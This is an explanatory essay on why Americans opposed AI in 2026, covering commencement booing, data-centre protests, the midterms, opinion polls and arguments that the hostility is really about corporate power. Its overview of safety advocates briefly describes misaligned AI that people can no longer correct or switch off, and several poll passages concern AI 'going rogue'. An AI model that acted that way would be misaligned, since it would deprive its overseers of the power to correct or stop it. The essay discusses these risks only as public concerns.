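# Why people oppose AI development: power, culture, safetyism and the dispute over real risks

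## What does it mean to say that opposition to AI is really about something else?

Opposition to artificial intelligence ranges from negative answers in opinion polls to street protests and local bans on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. It grew fast in 2026, especially in the United States, and so did the dispute over what motivates it. Some commentators see a protest against concentrated wealth and power. Others see a culture that has lost faith in technology, or a disproportionate demand for safety. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe object to all of these readings because explaining why people are afraid can become an excuse for not asking whether the danger is real.

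One graduation ceremony illustrates most of the dispute. On 8 May 2026 Gloria Caulfield, an executive at a Florida property company, told University of Central Florida graduates in the arts, humanities and communication that the rise of AI was "the next industrial revolution". They booed, and somebody shouted "AI SUCKS!", according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. Caulfield asked whether she could finish. According to The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, she then said that only a few years ago AI had not been a factor in their lives, and the crowd cheered. When she added that AI was now in the palm of our hands, they booed again.

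Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) lists similar scenes at other campuses. On 9 May the record executive Scott Borchetta told booing graduates in Tennessee to "deal with it". On 15 May students at the University of Arizona repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites (the English textile workers who smashed machines two centuries ago), thinks many of the students who booed see in AI "the cruel new face of hyper-scaling capitalism". *If you’re giving a commencement speech in 2026, maybe don’t mention AI* (2026) quotes the phrase. *A Seat on the Rocket Ship* summarises his view as being that the economy was already stacked against these graduates, that AI is its most visible face, and that the students understand this perfectly well.

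Erika Donalds, who founded an online school that teaches with AI, thinks the graduates who booed AI at commencement understand very little of it. Writing in The Washington Times (2026), she blames universities, where she says professors spent four years presenting technology as "something done to them" and success in business as morally suspect. An essay carried in Information for Practice's *Why we need to heed boos over AI in commencement speeches* also gives the boos a cultural reading, but praises them as "symbolic refusals of a worldview."

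Another explanation is that people have simply become too frightened. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing law, with some modification, can deal with whatever threats AI brings. The Patriot Post's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) calls the alarm baseless. Neither piece is about the graduates, but the same diagnosis is easy to apply to them. On this view, they want a guarantee against harm that no new technology can give. Critics call this attitude safetyism, meaning that safety overrides all other values.

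A crowd can include all of these people, but the accounts conflict about what was mainly happening in that hall, because they differ on whether the students had understood their own situation correctly.

### The parties and what they want

The general public is the largest party and the least organised. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), on her site jasmi.news, the journalist Jasmine Sun points out that most people know nobody who works at an AI company and have no way to steer the technology, so they use whatever leverage they can find, often at a planning meeting. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on a forum for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states organising against data centres. They complain about water, electricity bills and profits that go to shareholders thousands of miles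 away. The essay adds that none of them is protesting against AI in the abstract. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes an electorate that wants to protect what it has, "jobs, homes, time", and does not want to hear about transformation.

To build, AI companies need capital, electricity and permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, and can then write, program, answer questions or carry out tasks. Companies need data centres both to train the models and to run them for customers, so an argument about AI can become an argument about a local substation. It is hard to say where the companies stand on regulation. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* contrasts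 OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund with the millions that its president, Greg Brockman, gave to a super PAC (a political fund that may spend without limit) opposing state-level AI rules. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from responsibility for large-scale harms, while Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has again called for an international body to govern AI safety. The columnist in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* finds that proposal sensible, but imagines the public asking what the promised benefits are.

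Safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want technical safeguards, binding law, a slowdown or a complete halt. Much of their concern is about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. A misaligned chatbot may be a nuisance, but a misaligned system that can act for itself, and that people can no longer correct or switch off, could pose an existential risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. An obedient AI could also lead to such an outcome if someone used it to make a biological weapon. Safety advocates overlap awkwardly with the AI companies, since some work for them and several chief executives have voiced the same fears.

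Power critics see AI mainly as a means by which companies and the wealthy gain power over everyone else. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, for example, Merchant describes a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new machines as leverage over workers. These critics want accountability, bargaining power for labour and a different division of the gains. Some are impatient with talk of superhuman machines. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but think that both the prophets of salvation and the prophets of doom miss the question of who is responsible. Other power critics see no conflict between the two concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders attacks AI billionaires with a video made largely from the executives' own statements, some of them about AI escaping control.

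Accelerationists want rapid construction and few new rules because they think faster AI development is good on balance and most attempts to slow it do harm. Their best-known spokesman is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto listed trust and safety measures as an "enemy" (Fortune, 2023). In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (May 2026), he still argued that the long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, accelerationists have also had some success in Washington at tying AI safety to "woke" identity politics.

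### Cause, stated concern and justification

"It's really about capitalism" can mean three things. It can mean that resentment of the economic system caused the hostility to AI. It can mean that capitalism is what people are objecting to, once their objection is stated precisely. Or it can mean that the danger they named is not the real one and nobody needs to investigate it. Ward (2026), in *What you hate about AI is the capitalism*, quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang: "Most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." Chiang's sentence can have any of these meanings, and readers will tend to choose the one they already favour.

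Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can find a cause by comparing people or places, or by running an experiment. They can learn what people object to by asking them, though people may not know or may not say. Judging whether an objection is correct requires evidence about the thing people object to, rather than about the people themselves.

Students and graduates gave different reasons for objecting. Ethan Lubin, who booed in Florida and is looking for work as a video editor, told the New York Times that companies were using AI to replace artists. Max Pascual, who graduated in fine arts the same day, wrote that people who push generative AI do not understand that artists find the labour itself fulfilling, an objection that would remain even if everyone had a job. Maggie Simmons, a student in Denver who told NPR she would have joined in, mentioned the planet and harm to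 Black and minority communities. In Arizona, Olivia Malone, who is going to law school, complained that her university penalised students for using AI and then hired a champion of AI to address them. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) also reports her saying that students around her were yelling about the Epstein files, in which Schmidt's name appears (which does not imply wrongdoing), so some of the noise that day was not about AI. Nobody in these three reports brought up extinction, which counts against reading the boos as an echo of Lind's panic, at least in its apocalyptic form.

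The causes of the booing are harder to establish. Caulfield had lost part of the audience earlier in her speech by praising Jeff Bezos, which supports Merchant's explanation. But another graduate, Alexander Rose Tyson, said that the graduates were not booing from the start and that the excessive praise of AI set them off. Their cheer for the years before AI also suggests that they objected to the technology itself, or at least to its arrival in their lives. And when Jensen Huang, the billionaire head of the chip-maker Nvidia, told graduates of Carnegie Mellon that AI had "reinvented computing", there was no audible protest, though we would expect one if dislike of billionaires were enough to cause it. One quiet audience at a university famous for computer science proves little, but it does suggest that the reaction depended on the audience as well as the speaker.

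Donalds has some support from students. Sami Wargo, who booed an Adobe executive at Marquette University, said that most of her classes had banned AI while employers now asked her in job descriptions to "collaborate with AI". Her complaint is close to Donalds's own, that colleges prepare students badly and then tell them to embrace the technology. But hers is a practical grievance, which a student can have without having absorbed any ideology from a professor.

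Even if one of these causal stories is entirely right, the objection to AI may still be correct. If Lubin booed because he dislikes Bezos, studios may still be about to stop hiring junior editors. If a lecturer taught him to fear AI, the lecturer may have taught him something true; most people learned that smoking causes cancer from somebody in authority. Conversely, proof that AI was destroying entry-level jobs would vindicate a worry about jobs without showing that this worry made the crowd boo. A defence of AI also has to answer the objection that someone made. Steidler, in *Shame on the College Delinquents Who Mock AI Commencement Speakers*, answers the booing with the median pay of data scientists, $112,590, which doesn't address a film graduate's prospects in film.

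Students who oppose AI also use it, some of them to cheat, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, but that doesn't settle much about why they oppose it. Emkay Manfull, a first-year student in Florida who has given up AI, said that teachers and speakers kept telling her she would fall behind without it. People who give in to such pressure may resent AI more because they have to use it.

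Safety advocates get the same treatment from their opponents. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a run of online attacks claiming that warnings about AI are a paid "psyop" and the danger is invented. He replies by tracing the money behind the attacks to industry insiders who promote them. He may well be right. Knowing who pays for a message is useful, and is a good reason to check it more carefully, but neither side's funding shows whether AI systems are dangerous. Philosophers use the term "debunking explanation" for an argument that a belief is unjustified because of where it came from. To succeed, such an argument has to show more than a discreditable origin.

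Sometimes the three answers do line up. Sun cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that attitudes to technological progress depend on what it does to people's incomes. Hand-loom weavers opposed the power loom because it threatened their living. They were right that it did. There the cause of the hostility was also its best argument, and to say that the weavers' anger was "really about" wages would take nothing away from it. (Whether anyone should have stopped the loom is a further matter.)

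### From ChatGPT to the midterms

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading lab paused. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who was back within days. According to a second report in Fortune (2023), Andreessen treated the affair as a battle between accelerationists and "doomers".

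Governments shifted towards faster AI development in 2025. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January, and in July his administration published an action plan whose title began *Winning the Race*. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Luce (2026) recalls that industry leaders, who used to warn of extinction, also "radically changed their tune". Voters were already moving in the opposite direction. Critics of data centres did well in several state elections in November 2025, though Fortune (2025) cautioned that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind.

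In 2026 the opposition became national and, in places, violent. In one week in April, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "No Data Centers", and a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The suspect in the second attack had written a manifesto about existential risk. By August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described a cross-party movement, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) noted that candidates on both sides were running advertisements against data centers.

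Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November, while AI-friendly super PACs got little for their money. PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

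These results are easy to misread in the same way as the boos. Alex Bores, a New York candidate who favoured AI safety laws and was the top target of the industry's largest super PAC, lost his primary in June. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the winner had co-sponsored the state's AI safety bill and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, so the result was not a clear victory for AI money. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favourable to AI. But it was a bad year for Republicans generally, and without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, we can't tell whether voters were rejecting a view about AI or a party.

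## How many people oppose AI, and what reasons do they give?

Surveys measure opinion better than boos or election results do, provided that the pollster picks the respondents. Many online polls rely on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and some produce absurd results. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

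Roser, writing for the research site Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026, and in all of them more Americans were negative about AI than positive. He accepted only surveys with probability samples, which select people at random. McClain and Park (2026) report the Pew survey in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a survey that Gallup ran with Bentley University. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers called random telephone numbers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of two survey waves from the University of Pennsylvania, and Roser used the later one.

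| Pollster | Adults and dates (2026) | What the question was about | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in McClain and Park | 3,488, 22–28 June | Concern or excitement about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 3,270, 4–11 May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320, 16 June–19 July | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
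| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397, 19–23 March | Harm or good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

In the fifth survey, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults in October for ABC News and The Washington Post. Seventeen percent called AI "extremely bad" for society, and 2% called it "extremely good".

In a Gallup poll, 39% of people said AI does more harm than good, compared with 55% in a Quinnipiac poll. Much of the gap is probably because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, which just over half did, while Quinnipiac offered no such option. Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's, but its positive share was 25 points higher. This suggests that when people who would choose the middle option have to pick a side, more of them say AI does good than harm. The comparison is rough, since Gallup asked about society and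 Quinnipiac about daily life, and people may answer a live interviewer differently from a web form.

Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", could describe someone with strong feelings in both directions as well as someone who is indifferent. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, while 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both concerned and excited.

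Most Americans expressed a negative view of AI in response to Quinnipiac's question, but not Gallup's. A safer claim is that few are enthusiastic, since only 6% told Quinnipiac they were very excited about it.

Answers depend on how the question is asked, contrary to Roser's title. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. But in the same survey, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. Mentioning science probably makes answers more favorable. When Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, optimists outnumbered pessimists only in medical research, by 57% to 16%.

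Having a negative view of AI is also very different from wanting to end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's second AI poll, run in September and published under the same title as the first, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% thought American companies should slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

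### Was there a sudden wave in 2026?

Pew has asked about concern and excitement every year since 2021, and its figures do not look like a wave that broke in 2026. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, and has since been 51%, 50% and 52%. The big shift therefore came around the arrival of ChatGPT, three years before anybody booed Gloria Caulfield. (Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently, but that can't explain a jump two years later.)

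The total stayed flat because opposite changes among younger and older adults roughly cancelled out. Among adults under 30, the concerned share rose from 29% in 2022 to 42% in 2023, dipped to 39%, and then rose to 47% and 55%. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Gallup found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The 2026 increase is therefore partly a rebound, and it brought the share back to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, the share reached 47% in 2026, well above the 30%, 27% and 36% recorded in the three previous years.

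In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the net change may have come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one. By September the share expecting more harm was 53%, which suggests that most of the rise happened before the graduation protests and April attacks in the spring.

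Annenberg interviewed nearly the same people twice in 2026. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in February–March and 39% in June–July, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Among respondents under 30, the share fell from 53% to 47%, but with just over 200 of them in each wave, that is well within sampling error.

Pew's series is good evidence that a majority was already wary of AI well before 2026, so a general worsening of public opinion can't by itself explain that year's protests and election results. Pew and Gallup asked different questions and independently found a recent change among young adults, which is good evidence that the change is real. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) also reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally.

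Feelings can also become stronger without changing Pew's trend, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now furious gives the same answer as before. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* provides some evidence of this. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The researchers weighted their data, but the sample of 5,154 was not random, so the exact size of the increase is less certain than Pew's figures.

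Views on specific issues have also become more negative. Pew asked 5,273 adults a longer set of questions in October. Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast, and many more expect it to harm the environment and schools. Young adults drove the increase on both. People can gain new reasons for concern even if their overall balance of concern and excitement stays the same.

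### The parties changed places

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the gap had closed by June 2025, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. A year later, the shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, in figures that Pew published in September 2026 and Roser cites.

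During that last year, Republicans' views hardly changed and Democrats became more worried. From 2023 to 2025, the total stayed level while a 15-point gap between the parties closed, so views in both parties must have changed.

In the Rutgers University survey, the parties also swapped places on confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had such confidence. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure was still 46%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a similar change in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. Control of the White House changed between the earlier and later surveys, so some respondents may have been rating the administration that is promoting AI, though none of these surveys tests that explanation.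 But anyone who attributes hostility to AI to a lasting conservative or progressive temperament has to explain why the two sides changed places in three years.

The reversal is also fairly small by American standards. In both parties only about one person in ten is more excited than concerned.

### What people say they fear

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest survey of specific fears about AI, part of a series it calls the Anthropic Public Record. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over, in every state. Respondents selected which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally, then rated their worry on a five-point scale.

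Anthropic counted respondents as worried if they gave any answer above the bottom of that scale, starting with "somewhat worried". By this broad definition, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people relying on AI until they can't think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. Every other harm on the list, including AI "going rogue", worried at least a quarter of respondents but fewer than half. Anthropic's summary gives no exact figure for rogue AI, but it ranked below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism.

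The order of the fears in this survey deserves more trust than the percentages. Roser would have excluded the survey because YouGov's panellists are volunteers. It had so many respondents that the margin of error is only 0.6 points, but that covers only chance variation, not any differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. Anthropic also has a stake in the subject, and it chose the 20 harms. But Anthropic warns about AI escaping human control, so it had no obvious reason to want that fear near the bottom, and it published the counting rule that makes its percentages look high.

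Independent pollsters also find that fear for jobs is common and growing. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs was 71% in Pew's poll (up from 64% in 2024), 79% in Gallup's (up from 73% in 2025) and 70% in Quinnipiac's (up from 56% in April 2025).

Most of these people do not expect to be out of work themselves. Only 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports 41% for a broader question that also covered reduced hours. So if self-interest explains the fear about jobs, for many people it must be indirect, such as worry for their children or for the economy they depend on. Or they may be thinking about other people.

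Worry about job loss varies with AI use and education. In the Anthropic survey, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, against 70% of those who never use it. Using AI may reassure people, but it is equally possible that people who dread AI avoid it, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. The worry was also nearly ten points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not gone past high school, which doesn't fit the idea that opposition comes from not understanding the technology. Quinnipiac found almost no difference by type of work, with 73% of blue-collar and 71% of white-collar workers expecting fewer jobs.

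About a fifth of the people who worried about becoming dependent on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Anthropic calls the worry an anticipatory fear. Many of those who have it are presumably thinking of other people, such as the students they teach. Educators were among the most worried occupational groups.

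Which fear about AI ranks highest in a survey depends partly on the options it lists. In Annenberg's summer wave, 69% expected AI to be bad for personal privacy and data security and 61% for children's safety online, both more than the 58% who expected it to be bad for employment. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on areas of life and Anthropic asked about worries, so the lists don't conflict.

### One fear measured three ways

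In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned. The combined 73% is larger than the share who worried about job loss in the Anthropic survey. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports the lower figure from a different poll that month. Although this fear is widespread, it still ranks below crime and surveillance.

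Quinnipiac's question measures prompted concern. The interviewer names one danger and asks whether it troubles the respondent, who doesn't have to weigh it against other worries and can easily answer "somewhat". Quinnipiac also worded the question cautiously, referring to future systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair as long as "a risk" can mean a very small one, because Quinnipiac didn't ask how likely people think it is.

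The same Quinnipiac poll also asked people to rank two dangers. 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Most of the rest gave no opinion. This matches the order in the Anthropic survey. The drop from 73% to under half is not purely an effect of the list, however. Anthropic asked about AI "going rogue", which needn't mean the end of humanity, and it asked nine or ten months earlier, before the warnings about rogue agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September poll.

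Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with everything else in their life, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people which issues are most important to them. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Thinking extinction likely is a much stronger position than being concerned about a potential threat, and far fewer people hold it. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

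Subtracting that 25% from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expect extinction and treat AI as a top issue. So roughly 7% of the people who think AI will probably end humanity give it priority, compared with 6% of all voters. The figures are rounded, so the real share could be a few points higher or lower, but believing in the danger seems to make little difference to whether people call AI a top issue.

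A nurse might think there is a slim chance that AI will wipe out humanity, expect it to cost her hospital some jobs, and be behind on the rent. Without contradicting herself, she would tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned about human survival, rate job loss above rogue AI on Anthropic's list, and tell Jain's pollsters that her top issues are housing and health care. Safety advocates therefore overread the 73% if they quote it as the share of people who will vote on extinction risk, and their critics overread the 6% if they quote it as the share who believe in the danger.

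Fears that people rarely mention can still affect which policies they accept. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Respondents may have been thinking of fraud or chatbots for children as much as extinction, and it is easy to agree to a rule in a phone poll. But a politician could propose such standards without first persuading voters that the danger matters more than everyday concerns such as rent.

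### Data centres nearby

Opposition to data centres has grown faster than almost anything else pollsters measure. Between the two Annenberg waves, about four months apart, the share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. These were largely the same people whose view of AI's impact on the country had not worsened.

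Whether a poll offers a neutral answer affects the results here too. Quinnipiac's March poll overlapped with Annenberg's first wave but found more opposition, with 65% against an AI data centre in their community and 24% in favour, because it did not offer the neutral answer that 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose. Comparing Quinnipiac's 65% with Annenberg's later 61% would wrongly suggest that opposition eased between spring and summer. Annenberg, the only pollster to repeat the question, found a steep rise.

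Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons and let them choose more than one. Electricity costs came first, at 72%, followed by water use at 64% and noise at 41%. Supporters chose from a different list, and 77% picked jobs, 53% tax revenue and 47% the prospect of a local technology hub. Community groups raise the same three objections as the opponents, but the opponents' list did not include disliking AI or the companies behind it, so the poll can't show how many people also had those reasons. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

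Annenberg's breakdown by AI use is a better test of whether people oppose data centres because they dislike AI, and it suggests that this is not the main reason. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. Yet the two groups opposed building a data centre nearby at similar rates, 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users. Opposition also rose from 39% to 54% between the two waves among Republicans, who on average worry less about AI than Democrats do.

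## Is hostility to AI a protest against concentrated power?

Heavy users of AI who oppose a nearby data centre may only be worried about water and electricity bills, or they may also object to the people building it. Jasmine Sun calls the latter attitude AI populism. In April 2026, on jasmi.news, she defined it as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" and not only as an ordinary technology. AI populists think out-of-touch billionaires are imposing AI on an unwilling public so that they can lay people off and keep watch on them. It doesn't matter to AI populists whether ChatGPT is handy or Waymo's driverless taxis are a bit safer than human drivers.

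Sun also thinks the people arguing about AI have changed. Those who cared a lot about it used to know a lot about it. From now on, she writes, most people who regulate, protest against or talk about AI will be interested mainly in how it affects beliefs and political aims they already had. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also makes podcasts, she describes meeting labour unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights in Washington. All had lobbied for a long time and had recently noticed that AI affected their issue. Similarly, Sanders can cite AI as a new reason for single-payer health care, and the Pentagon can cite it as a reason to put private technology under government control.

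The argument that people oppose AI to serve an older agenda is more convincing about lobbyists and politicians than about everyone else. A voter who tells a pollster that he worries about AI may have no such agenda. An older motive also doesn't make a new objection insincere. A union that takes up the issue because AI threatens its members' jobs is doing what its members pay it to do.

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman puts more weight on what the companies have done, and gives five reasons for the hostility that he thinks reinforce one another. AI companies predicted mass unemployment, partly to impress investors, and people believed them. Employers and search engines then pushed AI on people who had not asked for it, which made it hard to avoid at work and at home. Data centres made AI's drawbacks visible. Technology companies had already lost the public's trust,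 and people associate AI with a handful of very rich men. Krugman denies that this is the usual suspicion of anything new, since Americans were very positive about computers in 1999, and 71% thought in 2015 that technology companies had a good effect on the country.

*Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces AI's concentration of power to about 2012, when researchers found that they could greatly improve AI models by using more data and computing power. A few companies owned most of both, hired the best researchers, and profited from an approach to AI that only they could afford. Newer companies still depend on these larger ones, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The institute says AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Even people who never use a chatbot may be judged by a bank, employer or court using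 an automated system, and they often can't see how it works or challenge the result.

The institute insists that all this is true whether or not the technology works well. That makes the argument hard to answer by improving the product, since a more accurate hiring system still leaves a rejected applicant with nobody to appeal to. But in the same report the institute calls AI a bubble with fundamental technical flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will entrench its owners' power. The institute acknowledges some of this tension and describes the companies' power as both real and greatly inflated.

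### Chiang's two claims

Ted Chiang made his case before any of them, and he has made two claims that people often confuse. In 2017 he wrote about technology executives who feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He argued that they imagined a machine that would stop at nothing because they ran their companies that way. On this account, power is the underlying cause of a fear that seems to be about machines.

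In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Ted Chiang said that fears about AI, and about technology in general, are mostly fears about capitalism. *Ted Chiang*, a post on the blog kottke.org, reprints the passage. Chiang asks us to imagine that the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thinks we would then worry much less about any new technology and could weigh its merits and drawbacks. In this account, people are consciously afraid of something companies do, which is lay them off.

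The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered the 2017 essay in a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He points out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, and nobody concludes that fusion power will never exist. A runaway AI may likewise resemble a ruthless corporation and still be possible. Alexander is right about that, and Chiang could still be right about the executives' psychology. But the resemblance is not much evidence for Chiang's claim, since someone who had thought carefully about machines that pursue a single goal might describe them in the same terms.

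The Denmark example works well for fears about unemployment, since a welfare state pays people who lose their jobs, but badly for several other fears. Welfare doesn't stop a terrorist from using AI to design a virus, or a pupil from forgetting how to write. More than half of the respondents to Anthropic's survey worried about becoming dependent on AI, and free health care would not obviously reduce that worry.

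Chiang's two claims lead to different predictions. If power is what people fear, they should say so when a pollster asks, and they should want someone to restrain the companies. If power is the hidden cause, they need not mention it, but people who distrust big companies more should be more hostile to AI, even if they give other reasons. Opinion polls are a fair test of the first claim, but to test the second, researchers have to compare people who differ in their distrust, or vary who controls the technology and see whether the hostility changes.

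### What people say about the companies

When pollsters ask about power, most Americans say they are suspicious. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) covers a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, the week after the University of Central Florida graduates booed Caulfield. YouGov asked whether AI companies were pursuing each of four possible aims, and the detailed tables from CBS News (2026) give the share who said yes.

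| Are AI companies encouraging AI's use to... | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 79% | 65% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 76% | 68% | 68% |

Respondents most often attributed the two unflattering aims to the companies, and three-quarters of Republicans agreed that the companies want power. But respondents could agree with every aim, and at least 49% must have agreed with both power and scientific progress. Believing that a company wants more power may also be ordinary cynicism about companies. Respondents weren't asked whether this frightened them or whether it was why they disliked AI.

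Adults under 30 were the least likely to see a grab for power, although hostility to AI has grown most among them. This counts against the view that anger at the companies explains the change in 2026, but with only one measurement, we can't tell whether young adults' suspicion has been rising too. Gallup did find that they became more sceptical this year about how businesses use AI.

Only 15% of respondents in the Anthropic survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust. Trust was almost as low for the federal government (20%) and for state and local governments (19%), but higher for independent experts (43%). If people objected specifically to corporate control, we would expect them to trust companies much less than government. Asked what would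 best ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, while 27% chose slowing development for safety. Many people seem to want companies held accountable, which is a complaint about power, without necessarily wanting less AI.

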